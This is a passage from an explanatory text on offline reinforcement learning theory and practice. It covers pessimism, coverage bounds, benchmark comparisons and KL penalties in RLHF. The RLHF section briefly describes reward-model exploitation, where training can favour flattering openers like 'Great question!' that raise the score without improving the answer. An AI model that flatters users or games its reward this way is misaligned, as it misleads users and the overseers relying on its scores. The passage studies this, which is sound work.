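Jin and colleagues constructed a valid penalty for *linear* problems, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on the resulting worst-case guarantee by more than a factor of about $dH$, where $H$ is the number of steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10 features and 24 steps that factor is 240, which leaves room for better algorithms, though none can eliminate the intrinsic uncertainty.

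### Covering one good policy instead of all

Earlier theory usually required data that covered every policy the algorithm might choose. The usual measure is the concentrability coefficient, which also appears in BEAR's bound. For a single policy π it is

$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

where $d_\pi(s,a)$ is how often π visits a state-action pair, with later visits discounted, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the pair's share of the data. If half the records come from π itself, $C_\pi$ is at most 2.

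Jiang and Xie compare guarantees with and without pessimism. In both cases the learned policy falls short of a comparison policy by at most a constant times

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of records, $V_{\max}$ the largest possible return, δ the probability that the guarantee fails, and $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\Pi|$ the numbers of value functions and policies under consideration. $C$ is the coefficient of the comparison policy if the algorithm uses pessimism, and otherwise the largest coefficient of any policy in Π.

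Suppose a task has 24 decisions with two options each, and every sequence of choices leads to its own state. There are about 17 million sequences, and for any dataset, at least one policy has a coefficient $C$ of about 17 million or more. If half the records come from one good policy, $C$ is at most 2 for that policy. The amount of data needed is proportional to $C$, so the pessimistic guarantee needs about 8 million times fewer records than a guarantee that requires the data to cover every policy.

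Rashidinejad and colleagues used the best policy's coefficient, $C^*$, to connect imitation with offline reinforcement learning. At $C^*$ = 1, all the data come from the best policy. For problems with $S$ ≥ 2 states and a single decision per episode, they proved that the expected shortfall of a lower-confidence-bound rule is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}}+\frac{S}{N}$$

for $N$ records, and that no algorithm can do better apart from logarithms. With 100 states and a million records, this is 0.0001 at $C^*$ = 1 and about 0.01 at $C^*$ = 2, ignoring constants. The rule thus learns as fast as cloning from expert data, without knowing that an expert produced them. For longer tasks, the data requirements in their upper and lower bounds differed by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 10,000 at γ = 0.99. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*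 (2026) reports that later work has settled the best possible rate for model-based methods.

Penalising each state-action pair separately can be too cautious. Suppose a first move leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and two value functions fit the data equally well. One assigns 10 to X and 0 to Y, and the other does the reverse. The lowest estimate for each state is 0, so penalising them separately gives the first move a value of 0, although its value is 5 under both functions.

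*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by applying pessimism only at the starting state. For each policy, the method keeps every value function whose Bellman error on the data is small and takes the lowest starting value among them. It then chooses the policy for which this value is highest. The result competes with any policy that the data cover. A policy that leaves the data need not weaken the guarantee much if the remaining value functions differ little there. The exact algorithm is computationally impractical, and the practical version has a slightly weaker guarantee.

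Some datasets give only one score for a whole episode. According to the 2026 paper *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Jia and colleagues showed in 2025 that regression can turn these scores into rewards for each step. The amount of data this takes depends on the coverage coefficient for single choices, which can be much smaller than the one for whole sequences of actions. If 24 two-way choices are random, a policy that always picks the first option has a coefficient of 2 on single choices and, again, about 17 million on complete sequences. The 2026 paper warns that learning may still need an impractical amount of data if the objective is a nonlinear function of the episode.

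### When good coverage is not enough

These guarantees also depend on the set of functions the algorithm can learn. One requirement is *realizability*, which means that the set contains the correct value function. Realizability and good data are usually enough in supervised learning, but Bellman backups can fail even with both.

Take two states, both of which always lead to the second state, with a reward of zero. The correct value of both is zero. Suppose the algorithm can represent only functions that give the first state a value of $w$ and the second $2w$, so setting $w$ = 0 is exactly right. Both targets are 2γ$w$, and fitting them by least squares with equal data from each state gives

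$$w_{\text{new}}=1.2\,\gamma\,w.$$

At γ = 0.99, each round multiplies $w$ by 1.188. An initial error of 0.01 grows to about 300,000 in 100 rounds, even though the data cover everything and contain no noise.

The backup gives both states the same value, but a function in the set can do that only if $w$ is zero. Most guarantees therefore assume *Bellman completeness*, meaning that the backup of every function in the set is also in the set. Jiang and Xie show that a pessimistic method needs completeness only for the comparison policy if the set contains the correct value function of every candidate policy.

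A better algorithm cannot always make up for the lack of completeness. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, made two assumptions:

- The Q-function of every policy is linear in $d$ known features.
- The data cover all directions of the feature space as evenly as possible. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix is 1/$d$, the highest value possible for features of length at most 1.

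A known lower bound shows that any algorithm can still need on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples to estimate a policy's value with useful accuracy, where $d$ is the number of features and $H$ is the number of steps. For 10 features and 24 steps, that is about $6\times10^{16}$ samples. The problem used in the proof has only two actions and a number of states proportional to $dH$. Ordinary least squares solves the single-step version, but over many steps the estimation errors can multiply.

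The result extends to finding a good policy. Suppose the agent first chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering the hard problem. Choosing well requires knowing whether the hard problem is worth more than 0.5.

This does not contradict the positive result of Jin and colleagues, because they assume linear transition probabilities as well as linear values, which guarantees completeness. Covering every direction of the feature space is also a weaker condition than covering every state and action, so Wang and colleagues left open whether realizability would be enough with full concentrability.

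No guarantee on the number of samples needed can depend only on the data's coverage and the size of the function set, even if the set contains the Q-function of every policy. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, using a set of just two functions and a concentrability coefficient of at most 16 for every policy. Under these assumptions, any algorithm still needs at least a constant times $S^{1/3}$ samples to learn a near-optimal policy, where $S$ is the number of states. This growth is polynomial rather than exponential, and a trillion states raise $S^{1/3}$ only to 10,000, but $S$ has no upper limit.

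The proof relies on data from states that no policy can reach. These extra records make it hard to work out how the reachable states behave. Foster and colleagues proved a second result for data that policies actually produced, with the same assumption about Q-functions and a coefficient of at most $C$. The number of samples is then at least a constant times the smallest of

$$\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\qquad 2^{C/32},\qquad 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}.$$

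The middle term is 4 at $C$ = 64 but a million at $C$ = 640, so this result is a serious obstacle only when coverage is fairly poor.

Both results concern datasets of separate transitions. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory, suggests that single-policy coverage may be enough if the candidate functions include every policy's Q-function and the data came from running a policy. The method would add up rewards over several recorded steps, which requires consecutive records from the same episode. When the tutorial appeared, nobody had proved that these conditions are enough, but it is known that including just one policy's Q-function is not enough.

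### Is pessimism the best choice?

Pessimism picks A in the opening example, but B might really be better. If B is worth 0.95, pessimism loses 0.35. If B is worth 0.25 and its one record was lucky, choosing by average loses the same amount. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proved that in bandit problems the worst case cannot separate the two rules. They studied rules that choose the action with the highest

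$$\text{average}+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, a zero α makes it choose the action with the highest average, and a positive α makes it optimistic. When the number of records for each action is fixed, every α within a suitable range gives the best possible worst-case loss, up to logarithmic factors. The action with the fewest records determines this worst case, and no rule can do much about an action that might be excellent but has almost no data.

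Xiao and colleagues proved that no offline rule can perform close to the best possible on each individual problem. For any rule, there is a problem on which it does far worse than another rule with good worst-case performance, and the ratio between their losses can grow without limit as the amount of data increases.

The criterion that favours pessimism divides the loss by how hard it would be to estimate the best action's value from the data if we already knew which action was best. On this measure, the pessimistic rule's loss stays within a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is now the total number of records. No such limit holds for the optimistic rule or for choosing by average. Jin and colleagues' optimality result similarly measures the shortfall against the uncertainty along the best policy's path. The criterion penalises a rule less for missing a good action when that action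 has few records. That seems reasonable for insulin doses, but less so when the aim is to find promising actions that people have neglected.

Pessimism also beats optimism more often when there are many actions. Xiao and colleagues compared upper bounds on the two methods' losses when a random subset of actions has unlimited data and the rest have one record each. With ten actions, five of them well recorded, pessimism has the smaller upper bound in at least 99.6% of cases, while with two actions the guarantee is only at least half. Optimism does better only when the bad actions have unlimited data and the good ones have one record each.

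A lower confidence bound is not always the best rule, even where the data favour caution. Rashidinejad and colleagues showed that if the best action in a bandit problem makes up more than half the data, choosing the most common action works better. If the best action makes up two-thirds of 100 records, that rule's expected loss is at most 0.003, while the guarantee for the lower confidence bound is on the order of 0.12. No single penalty strength achieves the best rate both in this case and when the best action is rarer.

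Guaranteeing a high return is also different from limiting regret, the loss relative to the best available choice. Suppose one action is worth exactly 0.5 and another is worth somewhere between 0 and 1. A pessimistic algorithm chooses the first, but the worst-case regret is 0.5 for either action. Jiang and Xie point out that choosing between the two at random halves the worst-case regret.

### From the theorems to deep networks

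The penalty in Jin and colleagues' theorem must be at least as large as the estimation error at every state-action pair. For a table or a linear model, such a penalty can be calculated from the data with a known formula. No such formula is known for the deep networks that practical methods use. The convergence theorem in *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) assumes a valid penalty, and the paper relies on an ensemble of networks to provide one. But an ensemble can miss errors that its members share, so the assumption remains unverified, like the one behind MOPO's bound.

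The method of Xie and colleagues doesn't need a penalty for each state-action pair, but it relies on completeness. Jiang and Xie note that enlarging the set of value functions can worsen violations of completeness, because the set must also contain the backup of every added function. In supervised learning, by contrast, a larger network can usually approximate the correct function at least as well as a smaller one. The coverage coefficient is also generally unknown, since it depends on which states and actions a new policy would reach.

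Even where the theorems apply, their numbers are far from practical. Rashidinejad and colleagues' rule for several states uses the penalty

$$\sqrt{\frac{2000\,\log(2S|\mathcal A|/\delta)}{n(s,a)}},$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $n(s,a)$ the number of records of the pair. With 100 states, ten actions and δ set to one in a million, this is larger than the whole range of rewards until a pair has about 43,000 records. In Jiang and Xie's bound, take γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1, a coefficient of 2 and a logarithm of only 100. Limiting the shortfall to 1% of the largest possible return then takes about 20 billion records, ignoring the constant, while a typical D4RL locomotion dataset has one or two million.

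## How the methods compare and what caution costs

No formula gives the right amount of pessimism for a deep network, so researchers have to choose the strength of each penalty or the number of networks. They usually run trial policies in the simulator and report the best, so published scores often depend on information that offline learning is not supposed to use.

### Scores under a fixed tuning budget

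Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, measured how methods perform when each trial run counts against a budget. They define a method as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each setting, which must stay the same for every dataset. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Draw settings at random from the ranges in the method's original paper, and train 20 policies.
2. Run each policy for many episodes and store the returns.
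3. Take 8 of the 20 policies at random as candidates.
4. Let a bandit algorithm decide which candidate to try next. Each trial reveals the return of one stored episode.
5. After a given number of trials, select the candidate that looks best and record its true average return.

They repeated the last three steps 500 times for each of ten algorithms on nine datasets. No algorithm did well everywhere. ReBRAC was the best at some budget on five datasets, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) on four. On the datasets outside locomotion, the methods with learned world models (MOPO, MOReL and COMBO) never ranked above sixth and never beat cloning at any budget. Their original papers had tested them only on simulated locomotion.

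The world models may not be the main weakness of model-based methods. When Jackson and colleagues kept MOPO's world model but trained the policy with ReBRAC, the combination beat the other model-based methods on six of the nine datasets.

More trials can make the choice of policy worse for a while. On Hopper's medium data, some ReBRAC policies had a mediocre average return, but their best episodes scored higher than those of steadier policies. Jackson and colleagues call them *distractor policies*. As the bandit gave each candidate its first trial, the chance of preferring a distractor rose. The temporary drop in the chosen policy's performance was larger with more candidates. This effect closely resembles the optimizer's curse, but with whole policies in place of actions.

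Cloning has little to tune, which helps it when trials are scarce. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov concluded in 2022 that it was the better choice when few trials are possible. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compares algorithms on 114 datasets and reports that the choice of settings can change both the scores and which algorithm performs best. It also derives default settings that transfer across datasets, which could reduce the number of trials a user needs.

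Another option is to choose settings from the logs alone. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) does this for a program that decides how long buses should wait at stops, ranking policies by the average value their critics assign at the end of training. This can expose settings under which the policy learned nothing. Using it to choose the best policy is riskier, because a high value may be an overestimate. Wu and colleagues found that average Q-values were poor predictors of which settings worked.

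If some interaction is possible, the trials used to evaluate policies can also serve as training data. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) alternates between evaluating policies and fine-tuning them, using 10,000 steps for each in every round. Splitting a budget of 160,000 steps equally among the candidates also gave reliable estimates, but each candidate gets few steps when there are many, and the result cannot be better than the best candidate.

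### Different costs on expert and random data

The older D4RL locomotion datasets show how the cost of caution depends on the data. These are averages over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, calculated from the scores that Jackson and colleagues obtained with their own code:

| Method | Expert data | Medium-replay data | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 103.7 | 28.7 | 2.7 |
| TD3+BC | 105.9 | 58.1 | 6.9 |
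| IQL | 104.8 | 66.7 | 8.1 |
| ReBRAC | 109.0 | 72.1 | 14.2 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 2.4 | 79.1 | 20.6 |
| SAC-N | 65.3 | 80.5 | 24.6 |
| EDAC | 28.7 | 81.3 | 13.8 |
| MOPO | 40.1 | 55.7 | 22.1 |

The first four methods train the policy at least partly to copy recorded actions, so they are reliable on expert data but perform worse when the recorded actions are poor. The other four apply pessimism only to values or rewards. They mostly do better than the first four on varied or random data, but they can perform very poorly on expert data, which contain few bad actions for a critic to learn from.

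The collapse of conservative Q-learning may be partly due to settings or code. It scored 12.2 here on Hopper's medium-expert data, compared with 111.0 in its original paper, which used an earlier release of the dataset.

### OGBench

Newer comparisons mostly use *OGBench* (2024), which has 85 datasets for walking, manipulation and drawing. Its tasks separate abilities such as stitching, planning over long horizons and coping with random outcomes, and methods that rank alike on older benchmarks can differ sharply on them. These success rates, in percent, come from *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose own method is in the last column:

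| Task | Cloning | IQL | ReBRAC | Flow Q-learning | Flow actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ant maze, task 1 | 0 | 48 | 91 | 80 | 94 |
| Giant ant maze, task 1 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Two cubes, task 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 22 | 31.5 |
| Scene, task 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

ReBRAC leads in the giant maze, as it did in the flow Q-learning paper, but nearly fails with the cubes. Some tasks do not show which method is better. In *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026), all eight methods scored at least 94 on one scene task and 0 on another. Most of the baseline scores in that comparison come from an earlier paper's table, so any uneven tuning in the original results carries over.

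*ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) has the highest average so far, with a fairly conventional design. It keeps an actor-critic with a cloning term but uses a more flexible policy, larger critics and a staged training schedule. It also drops the original ReBRAC's penalty in the backup, which had added almost nothing. It averaged 74.8 over ten groups of OGBench tasks, compared with 52.3 for the next-best method.

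This lead also reflects a large search. Tarasov and Katzschmann tried about 600 configurations on six tasks and fixed every setting except two cloning strengths. For each environment, they tried 16 combinations of those strengths on one task and used the best one on that environment's other tasks. Someone with only logged data could adopt the fixed settings but would have to choose among the 16 combinations without a simulator.

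### Turning values into a policy

Low scores can have causes other than bad value estimates. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) considered two: poor *policy extraction*, the step that turns the Q-function into a policy, and a policy that generalises badly to the states it meets in use. They chose methods that train the values independently of the policy, so they could extract several policies from the same Q-function. In 15,488 training runs over eight environments, they separately varied the amount of data used to train the values and the policy.

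The table gives some of their scores using the values learned by IQL. "Gradient" means training the policy to raise the critic's score directly, with a cloning term to keep it close to the actions in the data, as TD3+BC does.

| Task | Weighted cloning | Gradient | Best of several cloned samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
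| Large ant maze | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Hopper | 53 | 52 | 43 |

The gradient method beat or roughly matched weighted cloning in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value method. The extraction method often mattered more than the value method, except in the large ant maze.

Weighted cloning can only produce actions within the range of the recorded ones, even where the critic correctly predicts that an action slightly outside that range would be better. A few heavily weighted records can also dominate training, which caused the method to overfit badly on a dataset of 100,000 transitions.

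Park and colleagues advise always using the gradient method. That advice seems too strong for narrow expert data, where Choi and colleagues found that a gradient policy failed while weighted cloning kept a high return. Making the policy follow the critic more closely helps only where the critic is accurate.

### Unfamiliar states in use

Park and colleagues tested how well policies generalise by taking IQL policies trained offline on six D4RL tasks and continuing to train them online. They measured each policy's error as the distance between its actions and those of a near-optimal expert. In many tasks, the error on states like those in the dataset stayed flat, while the error on states the policy visited fell. The error on visited states was also the better predictor of performance.

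The results suggest that current methods may already learn about as good a policy as the data allow on familiar states, and that most of the remaining failures arise on unfamiliar ones. But an error that stays flat may still be large. IQL also keeps unseen actions out of its targets, so the experiment measures only what is left with that safeguard in place and gives no reason to remove it.

One remedy is to collect data that cover more states. When Park and colleagues added noise to an expert's actions during data collection, performance generally improved, although the recorded actions were worse.

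Another is to adjust each action while the policy is in use:

$$a\leftarrow a+\beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

This moves the action a short way in the direction the critic rates more highly, with step size β and no retraining. It improved IQL on many of the eight tasks tested. ReBRAC-v2 applies two such steps to each of 32 proposed actions and picks the one with the highest pessimistic value. The success of these adjustments suggests that critics can be useful for actions slightly different from the recorded ones.

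A third approach trains the policy to return to familiar states. *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026) adds noise to recorded states and rewards actions that a learned model predicts will lead back to well-covered ones. This method averaged 89.0 on 15 locomotion datasets, compared with 82.9 for EDAC, which does not correct states. SCAS, an earlier state-correction method, averaged 76.3, so correcting states does not guarantee a better score. In AntMaze, the two correction methods scored about the same, at 68.6 and 68.5.

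### Long tasks with no unseen actions

Value errors can build up even when the data cover every action. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a "combination lock", a row of up to 4,096 states with two actions in each. The right action leads to the next state, and the wrong one leads back to the start. The data covered all the states and actions evenly, so extrapolation error could not have caused any failure.

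Ordinary Q-learning still got worse quickly as the row grew longer. A version that added up 64 recorded rewards before bootstrapping got worse much less. In the longest row, this version needs about 64 backups to carry information from the goal to the start, while ordinary Q-learning needs about 4,096. Both matched their own training targets about equally well, but ordinary Q-learning's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. A larger network or a lower learning rate helped little.

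Park and colleagues then generated up to a billion transitions for each of four very hard OGBench tasks, about a thousand times the usual amount. They removed goals that might lie outside the data and confirmed that data from the same scripts were good enough to solve versions of the tasks with fewer objects. None of the four standard methods they tested, including IQL and a form of behavioral cloning, solved all four tasks. All four methods failed completely at arranging eight cubes, and a network 35 times larger did not fix this.

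Targets with more recorded steps helped on many of the tasks, as did splitting the policy into one part that chooses an intermediate state and another that moves towards it. SHARSA, which does both, was the only approach with non-trivial success on all four, though it did not master them. It chooses the intermediate state by sampling options from a cloned model and taking the one with the highest value, so it is still cautious in the way BCQ is.

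The drawback of these longer targets is that they assume short stretches of recorded behaviour are close to optimal. Because the data are idealised, it is also unclear how much of the failure on an ordinary dataset comes from the horizon, but eliminating extrapolation error would clearly not be enough on tasks this long.

### When imitation does as well or better

In their 2022 comparison of imitation and offline learning, Kumar and colleagues gave conservative Q-learning (CQL) and cloning equal amounts of data on simulated robot tasks. The success rates are in percent:

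| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

Without tuning, CQL did not clearly outperform cloning. Kumar and colleagues tuned it without trial runs. They took extremely negative learned values as a sign of overfitting and responded by randomly switching off 40% of the Q-network's units during training. When the values were stable, they used a regulariser that lets the network represent more. The comparison favoured cloning because they reported its best checkpoint.

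The noisy data made a larger difference than the tuning. They include failed attempts by a noisy version of the expert, from which a Q-function can learn which mistakes matter and how to recover. Kumar and colleagues also proved that when noisy data cover the states a good policy often visits, the bound on offline learning's shortfall grows with the square root of the horizon. The bound for cloning grows linearly with the horizon, even on expert data.

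Human demonstrations gave the opposite result in the robot study by Mandlekar and colleagues. In one task, two arms had to pass a hammer from a closed container to a bin. With 200 demonstrations from a skilled operator, plain cloning succeeded 17.3% of the time, BCQ 7.3% and CQL 0%. Cloning with a memory of earlier observations succeeded 71.3%, so on this task a memory helped far more than a Q-function.

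CQL can work on human data. After tuning, it scored 78.1 on Kumar and colleagues' hammer task, compared with 71.0 for cloning, and 79.1 on their door task, compared with 86.3 for cloning. The two studies used different robots and different amounts of tuning, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of human data.

Mandlekar and colleagues also found that success could change greatly from one checkpoint to the next. They tested the checkpoints in the simulator and reported the best one for each method. Choosing the last checkpoint, or the one with the lowest validation loss, gave worse policies, so even with cloning it is hard to choose a checkpoint when nobody can run trials.

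### Good scores from wrong rewards

A policy can also do well without learning anything from the reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward, and trained about 16,000 agents with five offline methods. On Hopper, a pessimistic method called ATAC often did better with these false rewards than both cloning and the policy that collected the data. Some of its policies also beat the one it learned from the true reward. The policies trained on false rewards also kept the body upright for longer, which none of those rewards encouraged.

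The explanation is that pessimistic methods learn to avoid falling in Hopper, because they assign a low value to whatever lies outside the data. An episode stops when the body falls, so the data contain nothing after a fall. The datasets for the false-reward tests also left out the final transition.

Suppose leaving the data has a value of −100, γ is 0.99, and a negated reward gives −0.5 for each step of hopping forward. Hopping indefinitely is worth −50. Falling after 100 steps is worth about −68 in total, with about −32 from the hopping and −37 from leaving the data. The higher-value policy therefore keeps hopping, although the reward penalises every hop. Standing still would be better under this reward, but if the data only contain moving bodies, a policy cannot stand still without leaving the data.

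More generally, the paper proves that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately maximises whatever reward it is trained on, subject to staying within the data over the long term. If every policy that stays within the data performs well, the reward hardly matters. The reward also hardly mattered with expert data, which contain essentially one way of acting. On the HalfCheetah and Walker2d expert datasets, all five methods reached expert level with false rewards.

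The effect disappeared when the data included many ways to keep an episode going. HalfCheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, however well the agent runs, and training with false rewards mostly did no better there than behavior cloning. On the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, which come from many different policies, methods generally needed the true reward to do well. CQL was also less robust to false rewards than ATAC, so the effect depends on the method as well as the data.

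This complicates the advice to collect varied data. Such data help a policy handle more states if the reward is right, but they also mean that a wrong reward can harm the policy more.

A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned the right objective. The paper recommends training each method on false rewards as well and measuring the data's bias as

$$\frac{J^*}{\max(J^*-J_{\text{false}},\,0)},$$

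where $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return and $J_{\text{false}}$ is the lowest true return among the policies trained on the three false rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of these policies earns 80, the bias is 5. If it earns 20, the bias is 1.25, and a high score with the true reward is better evidence that the method used it.

The same problem could arise with hospital records. If careful clinicians rarely gave dangerous doses, a pessimistic method might learn a sensible-looking dosing rule even from a faulty reward formula, and reviewers could approve its doses without noticing the fault. Pessimism can also work against the user when the reward is right, because a sufficiently pessimistic method will not choose a helpful dose that clinicians never gave.

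## Kullback–Leibler penalties in language model fine-tuning

Developers of language models usually learn the reward too, because nobody can write a formula for the helpfulness of an answer to an arbitrary question the way clinicians can for blood glucose. They ask people to compare responses, then use these judgements to train a *reward model* that can score any response. Next they train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for departing from the model they started with. This procedure, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), uses the same Kullback–Leibler penalty as BRAC.

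### The objective and the penalty for one response

The prompt $x$ is the state, the whole response $y$ is the action, and the language model is the policy π. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. To train the reward model $r$, developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability

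$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so the comparisons do not determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt.

Fine-tuning then maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

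For each prompt $x$, this objective is the single-state objective from the discussion of KL penalties, with the reward model in place of the Q-function. The best policy therefore gives each response $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.

A language model produces a response one *token* (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. The response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the model answers "Great question! Paris."

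| Token | Reference probability | New probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.02 | 0.40 | 3.00 |
| question | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| ! | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

The total log-ratio is 4.28, so the new policy is 72 times as likely as the reference policy to produce this response. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.43, which reduces a score of 2 to 1.57. The opening compliment accounts for 0.37 of that 0.43. If the reward model adds more than 0.37 for compliments, training can favour them whether or not they improve the answer. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the new policy's responses and is never negative, although the log-ratio for a single response can be.

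### From logged conversations to fresh responses

This use of the penalty has roots in offline reinforcement learning. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chatbots on a log of 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier dialogue models. They computed rewards mainly from users' reactions, such as positive sentiment, laughter and longer conversations. Each action was the next word, from a vocabulary of 20,000, and the Q-network bootstrapped from one word to the next. Taking the maximum over 20,000 estimates at each step could easily overestimate the value.

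At each word, Jaques and colleagues added the log-probability under a pretrained language model to the reward and subtracted the log-probability under the new policy, which on average is a KL penalty. Ninety crowd workers rated the chatbots on five seven-point scales. The average total was 11.9 for plain Q-learning, 10.6 for a discrete version of BCQ, and between 14.0 and 14.7 for three versions with the penalty. The penalised chatbots drew more of the rewarded reactions from users than the pretrained model did, but they did not get better quality ratings, so the penalty seems to have prevented damage more than it improved the conversation.

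*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) took the KL constraint from this work but changed the rest of the set-up. The policy, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, generated fresh responses during training, and a reward model trained on people's choices of the best of four texts scored them. When the reward model was trained on 5,000 such choices, labellers preferred the fine-tuned model's story continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for vivid description.

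Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 or 0.03 for summaries. For story continuations, they adjusted it during training, by at most 2% per update, to keep the KL divergence near 6 or 10 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. An average log-ratio of 10 nats corresponds to a response about 22,000 times as likely under the fine-tuned policy as under the reference policy.

The penalty has since become standard, though not universal. Many developers use it when training models on mathematics or code, where a program that checks answers can replace the reward model.

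### What carries over from offline control

The optimizer's curse applies to reward models as well as Q-functions. In Ziegler and colleagues' main experiments, the policy generated 2 million responses, but people labelled at most 60,000 comparisons, so the reward model mostly scored responses that nobody had judged. The labels were also uncertain, since even the researchers agreed on the best of four texts only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

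What differs is how the errors spread. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, set out the usual formulation. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, each new token leads to the next state with certainty, and the only reward comes at the end, usually without discounting. The algorithm can wait for that score and apply it to the whole response, so nothing compounds through Bellman backups. A score that is 1 too high stays 1 too high. (Some algorithms, including the proximal policy optimisation that Ziegler and colleagues used, also train a critic to make updates less noisy, but fresh responses keep correcting it.)

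Fresh responses do not correct the reward model, however, because it gives an overrated response the same score each time. Only new human judgements can correct it. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels on the current policy's responses and retrained the reward model 19 times during fine-tuning. On two summarisation datasets, labellers preferred the resulting language model to one trained without new labels in 64% and 65% of cases. For story continuations, the new labels made no clear difference.

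Two further differences help the developers. First, they have the reference policy itself, so they can compute its probabilities exactly, whereas BRAC had to fit a model of past behaviour. Second, the policy learns directly only from responses it samples, which slows its discovery of overrated responses that are extremely rare at the start. An actor that follows a critic's gradient, by contrast, can move straight to an action it has never tried. Zhao and colleagues stress the drawback of learning from samples, that a bad response loses probability directly only if it is sampled.

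### Three purposes and a target distribution

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for three purposes. It keeps the policy near the responses for which the reward model is valid and encourages variety. In the story tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

A coding error showed that text can be fluent without being good. The error reversed the sign of the reward, but training still pulled the policy towards natural language. The model soon produced fluent text of the kind labellers were told to rate lowest.

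Variety in a model's responses is worth preserving even when the reward is accurate. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that plain reward maximisation puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response. Even with a perfect reward, a model trained this way to write stories would always write the same one. With the penalty, the optimum is a distribution, which they interpret as a Bayesian update with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. They credit the penalty's success to matching this distribution rather than to maximising reward. The mathematics is exact, but the target distribution may still be a poor one, because errors in the reward distort it too.

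If the scores of the reference policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the target policy's average score is higher by $s^2/\beta$, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is $s^2/(2\beta^2)$. For $s = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, that is 2 points and 2 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is 10 points and 50 nats, and the reference policy would practically never produce a response with such a high score. Training may stop well short of the target, so the length of training can also limit how far a policy moves from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues measured a significant gap from the target on a test task after 2 million responses.

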